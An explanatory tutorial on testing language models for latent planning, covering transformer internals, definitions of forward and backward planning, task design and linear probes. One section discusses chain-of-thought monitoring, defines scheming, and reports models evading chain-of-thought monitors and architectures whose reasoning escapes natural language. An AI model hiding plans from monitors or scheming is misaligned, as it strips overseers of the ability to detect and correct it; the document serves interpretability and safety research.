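# How to Test Language Models for Internal Planning with Probes, Activation Patching and Steering

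## What happens inside a language model as it writes

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. In chatbots and coding agents, software picks one piece according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. This loop doesn't require the model to settle on anything beyond the next piece, but good text often depends on what comes later. A poet who needs a rhyme usually has the last word of the line in mind before writing the middle, and a speaker who says "an" instead of "a" has already chosen the word that follows. Similarly, a language model would be planning if it formed an internal representation of a later word, idea or action early on, and that representation shaped the text leading up to it. Testing for planning means working with the numbers inside the network, so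 it helps to know where those numbers are and which of them can affect a later word.

### From a line of verse to a list of probabilities

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and had them write the second. A good continuation would be "and hoped that dawn would end the night."

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. Each family of models has its own fixed vocabulary of tokens, so different families split the same text differently. Qwen3 (from Alibaba) and Llama-3 (from Meta) have a single token for a comma followed by a line break, while Gemma-3 (from Google) uses two. In a line that ends with "fright,", the word is therefore one position before the line break in Qwen3 and Llama-3 but two positions before it in Gemma-3, and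 an experimenter who alters the token just before the line break in Gemma-3 will alter the comma instead of the word.

The largest models that Ma and Rui tested in each family have these dimensions (the figure in each name is the number of trained weights, in billions):

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Numbers per vector | Layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 151,936 | 5,120 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 262,208 | 5,376 | 62 |
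| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 8,192 | 80 |

A lookup table turns each token into a vector, which in Gemma-3-27B is a list of 5,376 numbers. The model keeps one vector for each position in the text and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that modify them. The vector at one position after one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. The line about fright is nine tokens long in Gemma-3-27B, and the model has 62 layers, so it computes 558 activations, about three million numbers, before it writes the first word of the second line. If the model has already chosen "night" by then, some of these activations encode that choice.

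A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their description of the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) around this fact. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vector $h_{\ell,i}$ at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell-1,i} + (\text{outputs of the attention heads}) + (\text{output of the MLP})$$

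The running sum at a position is called its residual stream. Whatever a component adds stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it, so the stream works as a memory that all the layers share. A fact can be added at layer 20 and have no effect until layer 50. It can also remain through the last layer without affecting anything, which makes it harder to identify plans.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at position $i$ computes a vector called a query from the residual stream there and compares it with a key, another vector, at position $i$ and every position before it. The comparisons become weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head then averages a third kind of vector, the values, using those weights, and adds the result to the stream at $i$:

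$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, h_{\ell-1,j}$$

Here $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices of trained weights. Queries and keys determine which tokens the information comes from, and values determine what that information is. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found a head in layer 30 that, at the line break, puts about 0.99 of its attention weight on "fright". After this layer, the line break's activation can carry information about the rhyme, even though a line break has no sound.

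An MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the vector at each position separately, including any information that attention heads have brought in from elsewhere in the text. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length.

After the last layer, the model multiplies only the vector at the final position, here the line break, by a matrix that yields one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Software then either picks the most probable token or samples one according to the probabilities. With sampling, the same activations can lead to quite different second lines, so a single completion is weak evidence. In their patching experiments, Ma and Rui drew 20 samples for each pair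 of prompts in each condition.

### What carries over to the next token

Suppose the software draws "and". It appends this token to the text, and the network processes it. The final vector at the line break, which produced "and", is not used again. What carries over is the longer text and the keys and values that every attention head computed at every earlier position. Because no position can attend to a later one, these keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the software caches them to avoid computing them again. The vector for "and" passes up through the layers, drawing on the cached keys and values at each one, and the top layer's output gives the probabilities for the next token, "hoped".

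Attention is the only way activations at one position can affect those at another (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*). Information also moves only up through the layers, because the activation at layer $k$ depends on activations at layer $k-1$, at the same position and earlier ones. A plan therefore has to form at an early enough layer, as well as early enough in the text, for later positions to use it. Suppose Gemma-3-27B has something like "end on *night*" in the residual stream at the line break after layer 30. Four tokens later, at "dawn", layers 31 to 62 can use it. If the same content formed only after layer 60, only layers 61 and 62 could use it at "dawn".

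The cache can also carry much more information than the text. Choosing one token out of 262,208 conveys about 18 bits. The cache holds a large set of numbers for each position at every layer, none of which appear in the text.

A network trained only to predict the next token can still learn to store information for later, because training adjusts the weights to improve predictions at all positions together. An error at "night" can therefore change what the network computes at the earlier line break. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) used the term "pre-caching" for computing something useless for the current token because it will help with a later one. Under the alternative, "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the current token happens to help later as well. The evidence favoured breadcrumbs in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but pre-caching became noticeable in larger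 models.

Rofin and colleagues used a toy task to show that pre-caching can be necessary. The first half of each sequence was random, and the second half consisted of whichever tokens had most often followed the token "A" in the first half. To solve the task, a two-layer network has to mark the positions right after each "A", even though the marks don't help it predict the next random token. When the researchers blocked the training signal from later positions to earlier ones, the networks could not learn the task.

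So next-token training can produce preparation, but a large model may not prepare its rhymes, because there is an easier way to get them. The keys and values at "fright" also stay in the cache, so a model could write "and hoped that dawn would end the" without preparing a rhyme, then attend back to "fright" and pick a word that fits. The finished couplet would look the same as one whose rhyme was prepared in advance.

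### Written plans and latent plans

Models can also write out their plans. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, or working text, before they answer. Asked for the couplet, such a model might write that it needs a rhyme for "fright", list "light" and "night", choose "night" and then compose the line. Later positions attend to that plan as they do to any other text, and a person can read it. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls this explicit planning and uses "implicit" for plans held in activations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) calls the unwritten kind latent planning.

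A model that writes a chain of thought may still have a latent plan. When a prompt nudges a model towards a wrong answer, the model often writes reasoning that leads to that answer. Maar and colleagues interpret this as latent planning, in which the answer is in place before the model writes the steps leading to it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe the chain of thought as another intermediate representation, which happens to be in natural language and which training shapes to help produce the output. On that view, there is no reason to expect the chain of thought to be a complete record.

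Researchers mainly use three methods to look for latent plans. Probing trains a small predictor to identify a given fact, such as the coming rhyme word, from a model's activations. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run and measures the change in output. Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the output towards a chosen property, such as a different rhyme.

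A probe can show that an activation contains information, while patching and steering can test whether the model uses it. In Gemma-3-27B, a head copies information from "fright", the last word of the first line, to the line break. A probe at the line break might therefore recover the rhyme even if no later position used the copy there. Ma and Rui replaced the activation at "fright" with the activation at the last word of a version of the line ending in "fear". In one successful case, the second line became "and hoped that someone would appear", so the activation at the last word evidently influenced the choice of rhyme. Doing the same at the line break tests whether the copy there has any influence.

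### Why an unwritten plan matters

Internal planning is of scientific interest, but it is also a practical worry because a plan that exists only in a model's activations can't be found by reading its chain of thought. AI developers check on their models partly by having other programs read the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and safety organisations, called it a "new and fragile opportunity".

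Hanna and Ameisen connect this to scheming. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals the developers did not intend. Pursuing goals strategically involves carrying out complex plans with many steps. Balesni and colleagues note that scheming would be significantly easier to detect if a system could reason only in readable text. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of that class could evade monitors of their chain of thought, mostly in tests that instructed them to, though the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

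Still, holding a rhyme word such as "night" in activations for eight tokens is far simpler than scheming. The plan is a single word, and it is missing from the text only briefly. The worry about monitoring depends on how much longer and more complicated a latent plan can get.

### How much planning one pass can hold

Every token, easy or hard, gets one pass through the same number of layers, which is a general reason to expect a limit on what a model can work out before writing each one. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, concluded that a system taking constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Their example was a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. No procedure can guarantee an answer to every such question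 within a fixed time, yet the model answers as quickly as it would any other question. They excluded chains of thought from the argument because these change the prompt or the training.

This is a sound argument that a model cannot solve arbitrary problems in one pass, but a much weaker argument that it cannot make short plans. Maar and colleagues answer that people plan ahead when they speak, even though their planning is also limited, and that shaping a line of verse towards a rhyme does not take much planning.

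The cache does not remove the limit either. Information moves up at least one layer each time it passes through the cache, so a chain of dependent steps in Gemma-3-27B can pass through at most 62 layers, however many tokens it spans. Information can return to the first layer only as a written token, which is a good part of why writing out the steps helps.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps models can work through without writing them down. They used a star-shaped graph, with several equally long branches running out from a centre. The model was given the links and the node at the end of one branch, and had to name the first node on that branch. Nothing near the centre reveals the answer, so the model has to trace the whole path internally, and longer branches take more steps. Tiny networks trained from scratch managed three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B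 reached five after further training on the puzzle, and GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached seven from a few examples in the prompt with its written reasoning switched off. The test was lenient, since a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing with at least one number of branches.

These figures are not a hard limit of the architecture. Models trained on six or more steps did no better than guessing, but models trained on five could handle up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small networks learned at least 15 steps by training on shallow and deep problems together. Much of the difficulty seems to be finding the method when training rewards only the final answer. Models that could write out the path solved 20-step problems, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

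The limit on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down may also be rising. Anwar and colleagues observe that recent frontier models have become better at working without a chain of thought, which already casts doubt on the future of chain-of-thought monitoring. Some new models may also use more than one pass per token. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes reports that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that runs activations through the same layers more than once, so that part of its reasoning is not in natural language. Each extra loop lets a model take more steps in a row before it has to write anything. OpenAI researchers called the alarm over the design undue and said the company had limited its use of the technique.

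## Defining planning and choosing a task that can show it

Two studies looked for planning in Qwen3 models as they wrote couplets and reached different conclusions. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, even in models with a billion weights, while Hanna and Ameisen found that even Qwen3-14B rarely plans several tokens ahead. Some of this disagreement is about what counts as planning and what counts as evidence for it, so it helps to define planning before running any experiment.

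### When the future is readable but nothing is planned

The loosest definition counts a model as planning whenever someone can predict its later output from its current activations. Hanna and Ameisen offer two counterexamples, a model that always writes the same token and a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict either model's output many tokens ahead. But the counting model only has to add two to the last number, so it doesn't need to represent 6 when it writes 2.

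Hanna and Ameisen also tested the definition on real models. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. In Llama-3-8B, a small probe on the last token of the prompt predicted fairly well which of the four most common animals would appear (its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer). They then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the output switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change at all. The words before the animal also did little to indicate which one was coming, since a "small, curious fox" could just as well have been a mouse. The probe's success was therefore poor evidence of a plan at the last token,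 though a plan could still have been stored at other positions in the prompt, which the patch didn't change.

Better baselines rule out some of these cases. Ma and Rui speak of a "planning-compatible representation" only where a probe reads the later word substantially better than it does at other positions. The counting model would fail this test because its later output is about equally readable at every position. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, compared probes on activations with predictors that saw only the text so far. With this baseline, they could claim an advantage for activations only one story event ahead, instead of at least four. But the model computes its activations from that same text, so a good enough text-only predictor could in principle match any probe. When a probe beats a text-only predictor, it shows that the information is easy to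 extract from the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen therefore build cause and effect into the definition. A model that has read $n$ tokens is planning if it has an internal representation of some token or concept $t$ that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k>1$, so at least one other token comes first.
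- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to output a context that licenses $t$, meaning one that $t$ fits.

A model continues the prompt "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may represent Austin as soon as it has processed "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably plays no part in producing that word, and there is no backward planning.

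The expected way to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" is with "an accountant". If a representation of "accountant" leads to both "an" and "accountant", both conditions hold. However, the model might be treating "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen address this objection with sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where the number decides between "is" and "are" and the single-word explanation is much less plausible.

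Maar and colleagues use the same two terms a little differently. Forward planning means creating representations that encode properties of a later goal token, and backward planning means using those representations to generate the tokens in between. They call planning successful if the representations bring about the goal token and if the intermediate tokens make that token more likely. This is close to what Hanna and Ameisen call planning, but Maar and colleagues' forward planning alone can amount to little more than decodability.

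The two teams differ more in how they check that the intermediate words lead to the target. Maar and colleagues take a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", remove the first line of the couplet and the final word, and have the model fill in the ending. If the model produces the planned rhyme more often than it does for lines written to other rhymes, the earlier words favour that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen steer a model towards a new rhyme and compare an unfinished line from the steered run with one from the original run. Backward planning should make the new rhyme easier to reach from the steered line, but they found little sign of this.

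Neither check is perfect. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the new rhyme, which may have hidden a small effect of the context. In the regeneration test, a line can do well even if the model chose its rhyme only three words from the end, as in a line ending "in the night".

### Removing a plan to see what changes

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, define planning through sparse features, the mostly inactive units of an auxiliary model, each of which tends to represent a single concept. A feature must pass two tests. The first, future-token encoding, requires the later token to be among the highest-scoring ones when the experimenter multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns activations into token scores.

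The other test, precursor influence, is an intervention in which the experimenter subtracts a multiple of the feature's direction from the residual stream at an early position and lets the model continue from there. The test requires that the next token change, that at least one token between it and the target change, and that the target disappear from the output.

In one programming task, Gemma-2-2B had to write a program that sorts a list of tuples by their second element. The correct program contains `key=lambda x: x[1]`, and a feature promoting the token "1" was active 11 tokens before the model wrote that token. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed a bracket where it had previously written a comma, never wrote "1", and produced a program that failed its tests.

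Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature encodes the later token but affects that token only at the step just before the model writes it. They use "can't say" when the target already appears in the prompt or when suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense. By these criteria, Gemma-2-2B improvised when it completed a couplet about a carrot with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

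"Austin" should fail the test of precursor influence, because suppressing it would leave "is" unchanged. The criteria are stricter about timing than Hanna and Ameisen's definition. A representation of "night" that leaves "and" unchanged doesn't count as planning at that step, even if it changes "dawn" three tokens later.

They are looser about the intermediate tokens, which have to change but need not have been leading to the target. When an intervention changes one token, the rest of the text often changes too, so a later word can disappear for that reason alone. Future-token encoding only partly guards against this. Nainani and colleagues found features that passed both tests even though only one of their top ten tokens was a future token and the others seemed unrelated to the task.

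### Computing something early without a plan

Pre-caching, or preparing now for a later token, doesn't require the model to have selected a target. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* measured how much models gain from it. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ the weights as the model uses them at position $i$ (the weights are the same everywhere, but separate labels help to trace their effects). Training follows the gradient

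$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve the current prediction, and the terms with $j>i$ reward whatever helps with later predictions. The researchers trained "myopic" models without the $j>i$ terms and measured how much worse they did.

Myopic networks did far worse than ordinary ones in a toy task. The network received a random number $x$ at each position, and at some positions it had to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. An ordinary two-layer network computed each sine when its number arrived, before the sine was needed. When 30% of positions required a sum, the ordinary network's loss was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

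Myopic training hurt the smallest GPT-2 much less on ordinary English text. The loss was 3.28 for the normal model, 3.40 for the myopic one, and 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier positions at all. Removing the incentive to prepare therefore raised the loss only about 6% as much as removing the context.

A model can do either pre-caching or planning without the other. The sine network prepares for the sum, but it has no chosen target, and its earlier outputs don't lead up to the sum. The representation of "accountant" is a plan, but it isn't pre-caching if it helps predict the next token, "an". A backward plan has to help predict some intermediate token, so a search limited to information that doesn't help predict the next token would miss plans at the points where they take effect.

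### What a long-horizon claim would add

Suppose a coding agent finds a bug, fixes it and runs the tests. To call this long-horizon planning, one might want evidence that the agent represents a goal separately from its next steps. An agent that runs the tests after every edit may do so out of habit, without representing working code as its goal. The representation also has to be more than a copy of the prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probing GPT-OSS-20B's activations for the goal's location in a grid task. The prompt already contained the whole grid, so decoding that location might show only that the model had encoded the map.

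A stronger claim would be that the model weighs several options. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models keep information about correct continuations they don't go on to use, but a model can hold two options without comparing them. Nainani and colleagues found slightly stronger evidence in the untuned version of Gemma-2-2B. As it wrote a formula for tetrahedral numbers, the model had features for a "2" that belonged to the correct formula and for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong one. Suppressing the minus-sign features produced the correct formula. The two options clearly competed, but one may simply have been stronger, without the model comparing where each would lead.

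A model evaluates consequences only if the predicted result of each option affects its choice. An experimenter could test this by changing only the result and checking whether the model's internal preference flips. For example, the experimenter could add to the prompt that one of two possible fixes breaks a later step.

Finally, a model with a plan should revise the steps but keep the goal when something unexpected happens. If the test file turns out to be missing, its representation of the coming steps should change while the goal stays the same. A new action isn't enough to show this, because a model that works out each action afresh from the latest text would also act differently.

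These definitions make a ladder of claims, from weak to strong:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future content is decodable | A probe predicts it better than guessing | A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Future content is unusually accessible | The probe also beats probes at other positions, or text-only predictors | A rhyme that is easy to read at a line break, whether or not later tokens use it |
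| Forward planning | Changing the representation changes the later target | "Austin", if deleting it early removes it from the output |
| Forward and backward planning | The same change makes the intermediate steps suit the new target | "Accountant", if it also leads to "an" |
| Long-horizon planning | Interventions also reveal a goal, weighed options, evaluated consequences and revision | A coding agent that keeps its goal and changes its steps when a file is missing |

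The steps are not strictly nested. A representation of Austin could cause the later word yet predict it no better than a text-only predictor, because the prompt makes the answer obvious. Precursor influence belongs between forward planning and full backward planning. Ma and Rui's "causally active planning site" is a layer and position where swapping in the activation from a run with another rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme. Finding such a site is evidence of forward planning there, whether or not the words before the rhyme also change.

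### Whether next-token training rewards planning

A next-token predictor can represent any distribution over texts. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a response $r$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$P(r \mid p) = \prod_i P(r_i \mid p, r_{<i})$$

where $r_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $r_i$. If people plan their sentences, a perfect predictor has to reflect those plans, down to choosing "an" ahead of "accountant". Writing one token at a time is therefore no obstacle to planning, but training may still fail to produce it.

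Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, blame teacher forcing, which trains a model to predict each token from the correct preceding tokens instead of its own. They introduced the star-shaped graph puzzle that Xu and colleagues later used to count reasoning steps. In their version, the model must write out the whole path from the centre to a goal at the end of one branch. It could trace the path back from the goal and then write it in reverse. In training, however, the model is given the correct first node before it predicts the second, so it can find every later node by looking up the link from the previous one. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer.

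The shortcut works for every node except the first one after the centre, where the model has to choose among $d$ branches. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more about the path as a whole from predicting the later nodes. The only training signal left is whether it predicts that first node correctly. If tracing the path takes $l$ consecutive operations with $C$ candidates for each, the model may have to search through $C^l$ combinations, with no credit for getting only some of the operations right.

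The experiments supported this. After training on up to 200,000 graphs, models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path only about one time in $d$, no better than chance. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, nearly all the models followed that branch, whether or not it led to the goal. Training them to write the path backwards from the goal made the task learnable. Hiding the correct answer from the input during training also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs.

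Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same problem arises with stories. An author may have to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict that opens the novel. A model in training can infer the resolution from the pages before it, so it may never learn that the backstory had to be planned first. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that this is hard to test.

The failure on graphs is real, but it covers fewer cases than the general argument claims. Frydenlund, in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, showed that models can learn the puzzle with teacher forcing when the setup is altered. *Internal Planning in Language Models* also found signs of preparation under the ordinary next-token loss. In models trained on a path-finding task, early computations held relatively large amounts of information about tokens far ahead, whereas on a synthetic grammar this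 information decreased steadily with distance.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may weaken the pressure to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the mistake raises the loss at that one token. The model then sees the correct "an" from the training text, so "accountant" remains easy to predict. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it has written itself and receives rewards for the results. If it writes the wrong article, the article stays in the text and the following words have to fit it. Because poor preparation can affect the later text and lower the reward, the model may face more pressure to plan.

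So far, the support for this idea is indirect. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on planning measures than their base models. In Nainani and colleagues' programming tasks, the base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 problems on which the tuned version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version planned. The base model often planned too, but sometimes for the wrong token. However, instruction tuning differs from on-policy reinforcement learning, and the planning problems may simply have been harder.

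*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) argues that, in theory, reinforcement learning should produce better plans than supervised fine-tuning. In its analysis, supervised fine-tuning introduces solutions based on spurious co-occurrences, and reinforcement learning does better mainly because the model explores. But better answers needn't come from latent plans. Running the same interventions on one model before and after on-policy training would test more directly whether they do.

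### What makes a good test task

A test task needs a later target that an experimenter can check, and the target should appear at a known place. Maar and colleagues chose rhymes and answers to questions because general principles predict what kind of word will come and where, but the words immediately before the target don't determine it. Knowing the place also lets an experimenter state the horizon and intervene early enough.

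The task should allow more than one way to get from the prompt to the target. "The capital of Texas is Austin" is a poor test because there is only one natural way to reach the answer, so the model cannot choose a route that suits the target. The task also needs a matched prompt that is as similar as possible but leads to a different target. "Someone who heals sick pets is" makes a good partner for the sentence about financial records. Patching needs such a pair for its base and source runs, and steering usually needs two groups of prompts to compare. Ideally, neither prompt contains its target, because otherwise the model could simply be copying it.

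The model should also be able to produce the target at all, or its failures will be hard to interpret. Small Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog", so they had worked out the number and failed only to prepare the verb. The default answer should be wrong often enough that a model can't score well by always giving it. In Hanna and Ameisen's a/an dataset, 353 of the 458 nouns take "a", so a model that always writes "a" would score 77% without planning, which makes the "an" cases the more informative test.

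| Task | Checkable target | Known place and horizon | Freedom in between | Matched prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a/an agreement | Yes, the noun | Yes, usually right after the article | Very little, a choice between two articles | Easy, describe another noun |
| Couplets | Yes, with a pronouncing dictionary | Yes, the end of the line, about 8 tokens ahead | Most of a line | Easy, change the rhyme in the first line |
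| Question answering | Yes, the answer word | Fairly well, usually a few tokens ahead | Little in short answers | Easy, ask for another answer |
| Stories | Partly, people or models have to label events | No, events vary in length and spacing | A great deal | Hard, many things change together |
| Grid navigation | Yes, the goal cell | Partly, the number of moves depends on the route | Some, if several routes work | Easy, move the goal |

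Couplets offer the best balance for testing latent planning over several tokens. The target is clear, except that dictionaries miss some valid rhymes, and the model has most of a line to prepare for it. Article-noun agreement is easier to control but can reveal only a very short plan. Question answering can test the same choice of article in a more natural setting. Maar and colleagues wrote questions that point to one of two nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", along with neutral questions that either noun could answer.

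Stories allow much longer horizons, but the target is vaguer. Jung and colleagues measured the horizon in events and sorted the events by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the story's world. These categories apply to any plot, so stories can be compared. A language model identified the events, and a majority of three human judges accepted 92% of those they checked. But every story began from the same prompt, "Write a long story", so the study had no matched prompt that called for a different event.

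Grid navigation is the closest of the five tasks to an agent's work, and software can check every move. But reaching the goal doesn't show how the model chose its moves. Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) found in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* that GPT-2 models trained to produce shortest paths relied on the directions in their input instead of forming a map. A grid is therefore a better test if it has at least two equally good routes and the experimenter can move the goal without changing anything else. Changing the model's representation of the goal should then change the moves along the way as well as the final cell.

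## Reading future content from activations with probes

Probing is usually the first experiment to run on a new model, because it needs only saved activations and the text the model wrote next. Estimates of how far ahead probes can predict range from a couple of tokens to a whole response. Much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers had the probe predict and what they compared its performance with.

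### Building a linear probe

Suppose the task is to complete a rhyming couplet. The experimenter gives the model a few thousand first lines, saves one layer's output activation at each line break, and has the model write the second lines. The experimenter then labels each activation, for example with the rhyme family of the second line's last word. The label comes from what the model wrote, even if the rhyme was bad, because the aim is to predict the model's behaviour. Ma and Rui trained probes on couplets, and other researchers have trained them on agents that move through grids or shop online.

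A linear probe converts the activation $h$ into a probability for each rhyme family $k$:

$$p(y=k \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)_k$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per family, and $b$ has one number per family. Each row is a direction in the space of activations, and a family scores higher the further the activation lies along its direction. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only $W$ and $b$ to minimise

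$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid h_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2$$

The sum is large when the probe assigns low probabilities to the true labels. The other term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training data.

An activation in Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 numbers, so $W$ has 53,760 weights for ten rhyme families. If there are fewer training examples than numbers per activation, the probe can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its accuracy on held-out prompts is informative.

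The experimenter repeats this at every layer and at several positions. The horizon is the earliest position where the probe beats its baselines. Testing every layer matters because different information is easiest to read at different layers. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, could best predict the length of a response from the middle layers and the animal in a story from later ones. But 62 layers and ten positions make 620 probes, and the best one will score well partly by luck. The usual remedy is to choose the layer and $\lambda$ on a validation set, then report the score on a separate test set.

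Sampling limits how accurate a probe can be, because the same activation can lead to "night" in one completion and "light" in the next. Dong and colleagues avoided this by always taking the most probable token. For sampled text, they suggest averaging the label over about ten completions or training the probe to predict the whole distribution.

A probe can also be a small neural network, which can find information that no single direction captures. But it may also work out the answer itself. If an activation encoded every digit of a counting problem, a big enough probe could learn to count them, and its success would be only weak evidence that the language model had done so.

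### What to compare the score with

The simplest baseline predicts from the overall frequency of each label, without using the activation. Without this baseline, accuracies on different targets aren't comparable, as an example from *Internal Planning in Language Models* shows. Let $X$ be a random whole number from 1 to 10. If the target is always 0, a probe given $X$ can be right every time, even though $X$ is unrelated to the target. If the target instead equals $X$ half the time and 0 otherwise, the probe can be right only half the time, even though $X$ now provides about 1.66 bits of information about the target.

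Comparing average log loss fixes the problem in this case. Knowing $X$ reduces the loss from 2.66 bits to 1 bit, and the difference is exactly the missing 1.66 bits. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy doesn't fix it, because always guessing 0 is also right half the time.

A text-only predictor is a harder baseline to beat. It uses only the text up to the point where the experimenter saved the activation. Typically, a separate embedding model turns this text into a vector, and the experimenter trains the same kind of probe on that vector. If the two probes do equally well, the later content may just be easy to guess from the earlier text.

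Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed probes that succeed by memorising. A probe for parts of speech, for example, could learn that "walk" is a verb without the model representing its grammatical role, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out. In a control task, the experimenter gives each distinct word a random tag, relabels the data with those tags and trains the same probe again. The gap between the scores is the probe's selectivity:

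$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

For couplets, one could assign a random rhyme family to each word that ends a first line, so that every line ending in "fright" gets the same arbitrary label. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones may have learned little more than a lookup table. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

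Low selectivity is hard to interpret. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it leaves open whether the probe relied on spurious features. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real tags, although it had appeared highly selective on another test. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. An activation that identifies a word does contain information about its random tag, because the word determines the tag.

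It helps to design the control around the shortcut a probe seems most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a given activation from a chain of thought would succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on real labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes had a higher AUROC than their controls (0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking), by an average of about 0.28 in the Llama model they tested and 0.26 in the Qwen model.

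The split between training and test data can also inflate a probe's score. Activations from the same story reflect the same characters, setting and style. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can do well by recognising the story. All activations from one story or problem should therefore go into the same set. With couplets, it also helps to use different rhyme words in the two sets, because a probe trained on examples where "fright" leads to "night" can repeat that association in the test.

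### Predicting a whole response from the prompt

This line of work goes back to *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which used a linear approximation to recover information about several later tokens from a single activation. Dong and colleagues looked for information about the response as a whole. They saved activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained probes with one hidden layer to predict six attributes:

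- how many tokens the response would have
- how many steps a maths solution would take
- which animal would appear in a story
- which multiple-choice answer the model would give after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

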